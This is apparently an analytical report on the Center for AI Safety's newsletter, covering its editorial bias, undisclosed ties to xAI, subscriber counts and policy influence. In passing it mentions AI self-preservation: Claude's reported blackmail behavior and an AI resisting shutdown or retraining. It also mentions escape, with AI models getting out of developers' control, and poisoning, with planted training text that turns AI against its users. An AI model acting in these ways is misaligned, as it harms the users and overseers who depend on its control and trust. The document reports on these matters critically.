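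The writers name CAIS as the source in their first sentence but report no criticism of the theory. They could have noted, for example, that an AI that protects the people it knows might care little about everyone else, or that it might resist shutdown or retraining if either would destroy the pattern it wants to keep. In the same issue's list of short items, they mention that Anthropic had traced Claude's blackmail behavior to online text that depicts AI systems as villainous or bent on self-preservation, but they don't connect this with a theory that relies on self-preservation to make AI safe. Their language also drifts toward agreement. They write that the theory "suggests" something in the introduction and that it "shows" the same thing four paragraphs later. They end the story by saying that relationships may come to matter more than rules, without attributing the idea to anyone.

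In the next issue, the Center for AI Safety covered its paper on "deterrence by betrayal". The paper argues that rival states, AI developers and even disgruntled engineers could turn an AI system against the people who use it. One cheap method is to plant text online that ends up in the system's training data, and developers can't reliably prevent this. Governments and companies that understand the danger should therefore hesitate to use AI for high-stakes purposes or let it develop its own successors, which could slow the AI race.

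The argument depends on whether decision-makers understand the risk. An army that underestimates it might not be deterred and could still suffer the betrayal. The writers first include this condition, saying that decision-makers who see a significant risk "might be deterred", but three sentences later they drop it and say that the risk "therefore deters reckless AI development". An outside expert might have caught this, but the story doesn't include one.

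AISN was covering CAIS's work in this way long before 2026. One of the three main stories in #40 was about a CAIS paper that found that around half of the AI safety benchmarks it examined largely track a model's general ability. The paper also criticized the "intuitive arguments" of other safety researchers, and the story didn't include a reply from any of them. One of the three main stories in #42 summarized a chapter from CAIS's textbook. CAIS labeled all of these as its own work, but readers can't tell whether an outside group's paper on Eigenism would have been a main story.

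The writers also link regularly to AI Frontiers, whose editor-in-chief is Hendrycks. In AISN #73, two of the four items under "Civil Society" are AI Frontiers essays. The writers name the publication both times, but a newcomer would learn that it is part of CAIS's work only from the links at the foot of the issue.

### xAI, and other safety campaigners

CAIS is least open about its tie to xAI. It announced in AISN #28 that it was advising xAI and government bodies, and *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (Edson, 2025), a CAIS course announcement, also mentions Hendrycks's advisory role. But the newsletter's writers leave the tie out when xAI is in the news. In #40 they reported that xAI's new model, Grok-2, was about as good as models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and did not mention that CAIS had advised the company. The story on Musk's lawsuit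 in #73 does not disclose the tie either, although xAI competes directly with OpenAI.

The lawsuit story doesn't favor Musk. The writers include Altman's claim that Musk had wanted "total control" of OpenAI, and Musk's admission that xAI had "partly" trained its models on outputs from OpenAI's. They are equally critical of OpenAI, and report that its president, Greg Brockman, had asked in his diary what would take him to $1 billion. The story is fair, and one sentence about Hendrycks's role would have kept readers from suspecting otherwise.

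Disputes within the safety movement are also awkward for CAIS. The subtitle of AISN #85, of 10 November 2026, includes "AI safety advocates clash over strategy". "Clash" is a neutral word, but the subtitle reads as if CAIS were an outside observer. Four weeks earlier, CAIS had featured a campaign in which it takes part, and a dispute over strategy is partly about choices like that one. The issue's main headline, "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation", is welcome news for CAIS, whose sister group lobbies for regulation, so there is good reason to check it against other accounts of the election.

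### Whether readers can allow for the bias

The strongest evidence of bias is in what the writers select. All three items under "Opinion" in AISN #40 criticize AI companies or their leaders, and one of them attacks the industry's opposition to SB 1047. This can happen without anyone at CAIS ordering it, because writers who share its mission will naturally find such articles more interesting. Disclosing CAIS's interest doesn't solve the problem, because readers still don't get the arguments that a neutral writer would have added.

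In the newsletter's defense, CAIS puts its name in the first line of every issue and links to its sources, so readers can check its claims. Some readers clearly know they are getting CAIS's side. The commenter who asked for clarification under #40 usually disagreed with CAIS and was reading "to get your side of the story". A well-sourced statement of one side is useful to such a reader, and the bias does little harm.

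But CAIS writes for people who are new to the subject, and the name *AI Safety Newsletter* sounds more like a trade bulletin than the work of a campaign group. A newcomer is unlikely to notice that a story on SB 1047 leaves out OpenAI's objections, or to look for them after reading a note in brackets about a co-sponsor.

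## Who reads it and what effect can be shown

In its advertisement for an editor, the Center for AI Safety describes the newsletter's readers as "a broad audience" that includes researchers, policymakers, practitioners and "concerned citizens". In the next paragraph it asks for someone who can pick stories "for an AI safety audience", which sounds like a smaller group that already follows the subject. On the Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers, the Center says the newsletter is "written for a general audience".

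These readers need different things. A congressional aide following a bill needs its number, its sponsors and the date of the next vote. A researcher can read the paper AISN summarizes, while a worried parent may first need to learn what a language model is. A five- or ten-minute issue can't serve all of them equally well, and the promise of "no technical background required" favors the parent.

The comments give a little evidence of who reads the newsletter. Under the Center for AI Safety's review of 2024, one commenter advertised the products of Datumo, a company that tests language models, and another thanked the center for its course on AI safety. Neither mentioned working in government, but two commenters are too few to represent the readership.

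### Subscribers

CAIS has given three subscriber figures, two in its annual reviews and one on the newsletter's sign-up page.

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | "over 7,500" | Two newsletters together |
| December 2024 | "greater than 24,000" | AISN alone |
| Late May 2026 | "Over 23,000" | AISN alone |

The first figure, "over 7,500", isn't comparable with the others because it covers two newsletters, presumably AISN and the more technical *ML Safety Newsletter*. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave it in its review of 2023 and may have counted people twice if they subscribed to both. A year later, CAIS reported that AISN's own total had tripled in 2024. That implies about 8,000 subscribers at the start of the year, slightly more than the figure for both newsletters. The two statements can both be true, since "over 7,500" could mean 8,000 and "tripled" is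 no doubt rounded. But CAIS may also have compared AISN's new total with the old combined one, in which case AISN grew even faster than CAIS reported.

The other two figures suggest that growth then stopped. "Over 23,000", on the Center for AI Safety's sign-up page, probably means fewer than 24,000, so AISN seems to have lost a few subscribers over 17 months and 28 issues. CAIS may have deleted addresses that no longer worked, or Substack may count subscribers differently than CAIS did in its review. Even so, the newsletter is no longer growing as it did in 2024, when it gained roughly 16,000 subscribers.

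It isn't clear why AISN gained so many subscribers in 2024. CAIS sent fewer issues that year than in any other, so frequency can't be the reason. The fight over SB 1047 brought CAIS publicity, and its textbook and online course may have brought in students. Substack also lets publications recommend each other to new subscribers. CAIS recommends the campaign group ControlAI and a newsletter on the EU's AI Act this way, among others. If other publications were recommending AISN in 2024, some of its new subscribers may have joined with one click while signing up for another publication.

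The May 2026 figure is also too early to show whether Hiscott has attracted readers, because it dates from the week before AISN #74, her first known issue. That was before the summer's news about AI models escaping from their developers, which could have brought in many readers.

A subscriber count gives little information about an audience. Some subscribers never open the emails. Substack shows publishers how many people do, but CAIS doesn't give that figure in either review. Forwarding could also add readers who aren't counted. For example, one subscriber in a congressional office could pass an issue on to a dozen colleagues.

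CAIS may not know much about its subscribers. The Center for AI Safety's *Terms of Service* (2025) mentions only one piece of personal information, an email address. An address ending in ".gov" reveals the subscriber's employer, but most people probably sign up with a private one. Under the same terms, subscribers also agree to receive emails about "other CAIS projects", and the unsubscribe link in an email stops only the messages about that project. CAIS can therefore also use the list to advertise a course or ask for support.

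### Likes, listeners and forum posts

Likes are a rough measure of interest in a particular issue. The twelve issues from June to November 2026 have between 16 and 56 likes each on the Center for AI Safety's Substack page, an average of about 35, or fewer than two per thousand subscribers. Most people who read an email never visit the website to like it, so likes are a poor measure of how many people read an issue.

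Of the twelve issues, the four with the most likes came out in a row, from #78 to #81, in August and September. Three of them led with AI models escaping their developers' control or with cyberattacks, and the fourth with an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Issues that led with politics got fewer likes. The one on US-China talks has 26, the one on the White House accord 30, and the one on the midterm elections 16, the lowest of the twelve. Readers seem to prefer stories about AI misbehaving to stories about what governments are doing about it, although a difference of 20 or 30 likes could easily have other causes. If the pattern is real, it gives the writers a reason to choose frightening stories, and it would be surprising in a readership made up largely of policymakers.

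There is less evidence about the audience for the audio version. The company TYPE III AUDIO narrates it, and the podcast's page on Apple Podcasts gives no listener numbers. By mid-May 2026, the directory Play Podcasts listed 78 episodes, with a median length of 11 minutes. There were more episodes than newsletter issues because the podcast also includes readings of other publications by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). On Castbox, a smaller podcast app, the show had 8 subscribers and 45 plays in late 2024. These figures are weak evidence of the total audience because CAIS directs listeners to Spotify and Apple.

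Forum members vote on posts, and established members' votes count for more. AISN's first six issues each earned at least 32 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, and no later issue on the lists below has done as well.

| Forum | Issues listed | Points per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Forum | #1 to #6 | 32 to 60 |
| Effective Altruism Forum | #7 to #33, with gaps | 5 to 30 |
| Effective Altruism Forum | #34 to #42 | 6 to 21 |
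| LessWrong | 18 issues from #49 to #70 | 5 to 10 |

The figures for #34 to #42 come from the forum page *Center for AI Safety*, and the LessWrong figures come from the page of Hendrycks's account, Dan H. None of the 18 issues on LessWrong drew more than one comment. Ten points could come from the votes of just a few established members.

This doesn't show that AISN is failing, since the forums are a poor place to look for its intended readers. Forum members follow AI closely and have usually heard the news before AISN summarizes it. They respond better when CAIS has something new to offer. Its announcement of $250,000 in prizes for safety benchmarks received 47 points on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, more than twice as many as the newsletter issue posted nine days later. Reposting takes CAIS almost no effort and may help a few newcomers find the newsletter.

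### Compared with other newsletters

The monthly newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also campaigns on the risks of AI, has about three times as many subscribers as AISN. Its December issue, *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), went to "70,000+ subscribers". The institute is eight years older than CAIS, so it has had longer to build its list.

Like AISN, the institute's newsletter covers AI laws and companies for a general reader and includes plenty of news about its publisher. The first of the three main items in the December issue was the institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades AI companies. The tone is more partisan than AISN's. In an item on New York's new AI safety law, the writers called its passage "a huge win" and quoted the institute's head of US policy on "Silicon Valley oligarchs". The institute also publishes separate newsletters for more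 specialized readers on autonomous weapons, the EU's AI Act and global governance, while AISN has to cover all of these subjects for all its readers.

Organizations don't always keep their subscriber counts up to date. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute claimed "40,000+" subscribers in the middle of its newsletter page and "70,000+" at the bottom. The smaller number is probably outdated. The "over 23,000" on AISN's sign-up page may be more reliable if Substack generates it automatically, but outsiders can't check either organization's list.

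One prominent recommendation of AISN is only limited evidence of its reputation. Lizka (2023), in *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources*, puts AISN first among newsletters on AI safety for a general audience. Lizka ran the Effective Altruism Newsletter and knew the field, but the list's description of AISN, as the work of "the experts at the Center for AI Safety", is CAIS's own advertising copy. Lizka admits to quoting many descriptions almost word for word and to not having read much of what is on the list. The entry therefore shows that AISN was well known among effective altruists, but not that Lizka thought it was good.

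The list also shows how much competition AISN has for policymakers' attention. The same section includes *Transformer*, a weekly briefing on AI policy by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, and *AI Policy Weekly*, which a separate group, the Center for AI Policy, wrote for people working on AI policy in the United States. A newsletter from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology appears further down. An aide with time for only one would have good reasons to choose a specialist publication over AISN.

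### Influence on policymakers

The clearest evidence of influence would be a committee report that cited AISN, or a legislator who described learning something from it. But even a thorough count of citations would probably miss much of this influence, because AISN mostly summarizes other people's work. A careful aide who learned about the attacks on water systems from issue #80 would cite the federal agencies' warning, since it is the better source. A citation would also show only that somebody had read an issue, not that it had changed a decision.

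In both of its annual reviews, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gives only the number of subscribers for the newsletter, and doesn't name a law, an official or a decision that the newsletter influenced. It had good reason to mention any such influence, since both reviews end with a request for donations. CAIS has better evidence for some of its other projects. It surveyed the laboratories that used the computing cluster it lends to researchers, and 70% of those that replied said their project would not have been possible on the same scale without the cluster. It also surveyed the guests at a workshop on law and AI safety, 91% of whom had found it very useful for meeting collaborators. A year later, CAIS reported that papers produced with the cluster had been cited more than 4,000 times.

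CAIS reached governments more directly with its 2023 statement on extinction risk than with the newsletter. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded that his government was "looking very carefully at this". A reporter asked the White House press secretary about the statement, and the president of the European Commission read it out in full in her annual address. CAIS concluded that it had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in the United States and Britain. These responses show that leaders noticed the statement, but not that it significantly affected their thinking, since politicians often promise to look carefully at an issue.

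The politicians' response can't be credited to AISN, which was seven weeks old when the statement came out. They were reacting to the famous signatories and to front-page news. AISN reported on the statement afterwards, in issue #9, which received 12 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, fewer than any of the eight issues before it.

CAIS advised the British government on the scientific part of its 2023 AI Safety Summit. In July 2024, CAIS and the CAIS Action Fund held a launch event in Washington for more than 100 guests, including several members of Congress. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Representative French Hill, a Republican, gave the main speeches. The same year, the Action Fund helped lead a letter in which more than 80 technology organizations asked Congress to fully fund the AI work of NIST, the federal standards agency. It also organized a bipartisan letter from members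 of Congress, and CAIS says the fund "successfully advocated" for $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute. Many organizations wanted more money for this kind of work, so it is hard to say how much the Action Fund contributed to the result, and harder to say how much the newsletter did.

Some of the guests in Washington may have been reading AISN for months, and it may have made them more willing to come. They could just as easily have met CAIS's staff at the event and subscribed afterwards. Only CAIS could tell which, by comparing its guest list with subscription dates.

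The newsletter might also affect policy through ordinary subscribers who write to their representatives or sign petitions. If one in a hundred of its subscribers responded to an appeal, about 230 people would take part. A state legislator's office would notice 230 letters about one bill, but the same number would matter less in a larger campaign. More than 7,000 people signed the petition for SB 1047, and the governor still vetoed the bill.
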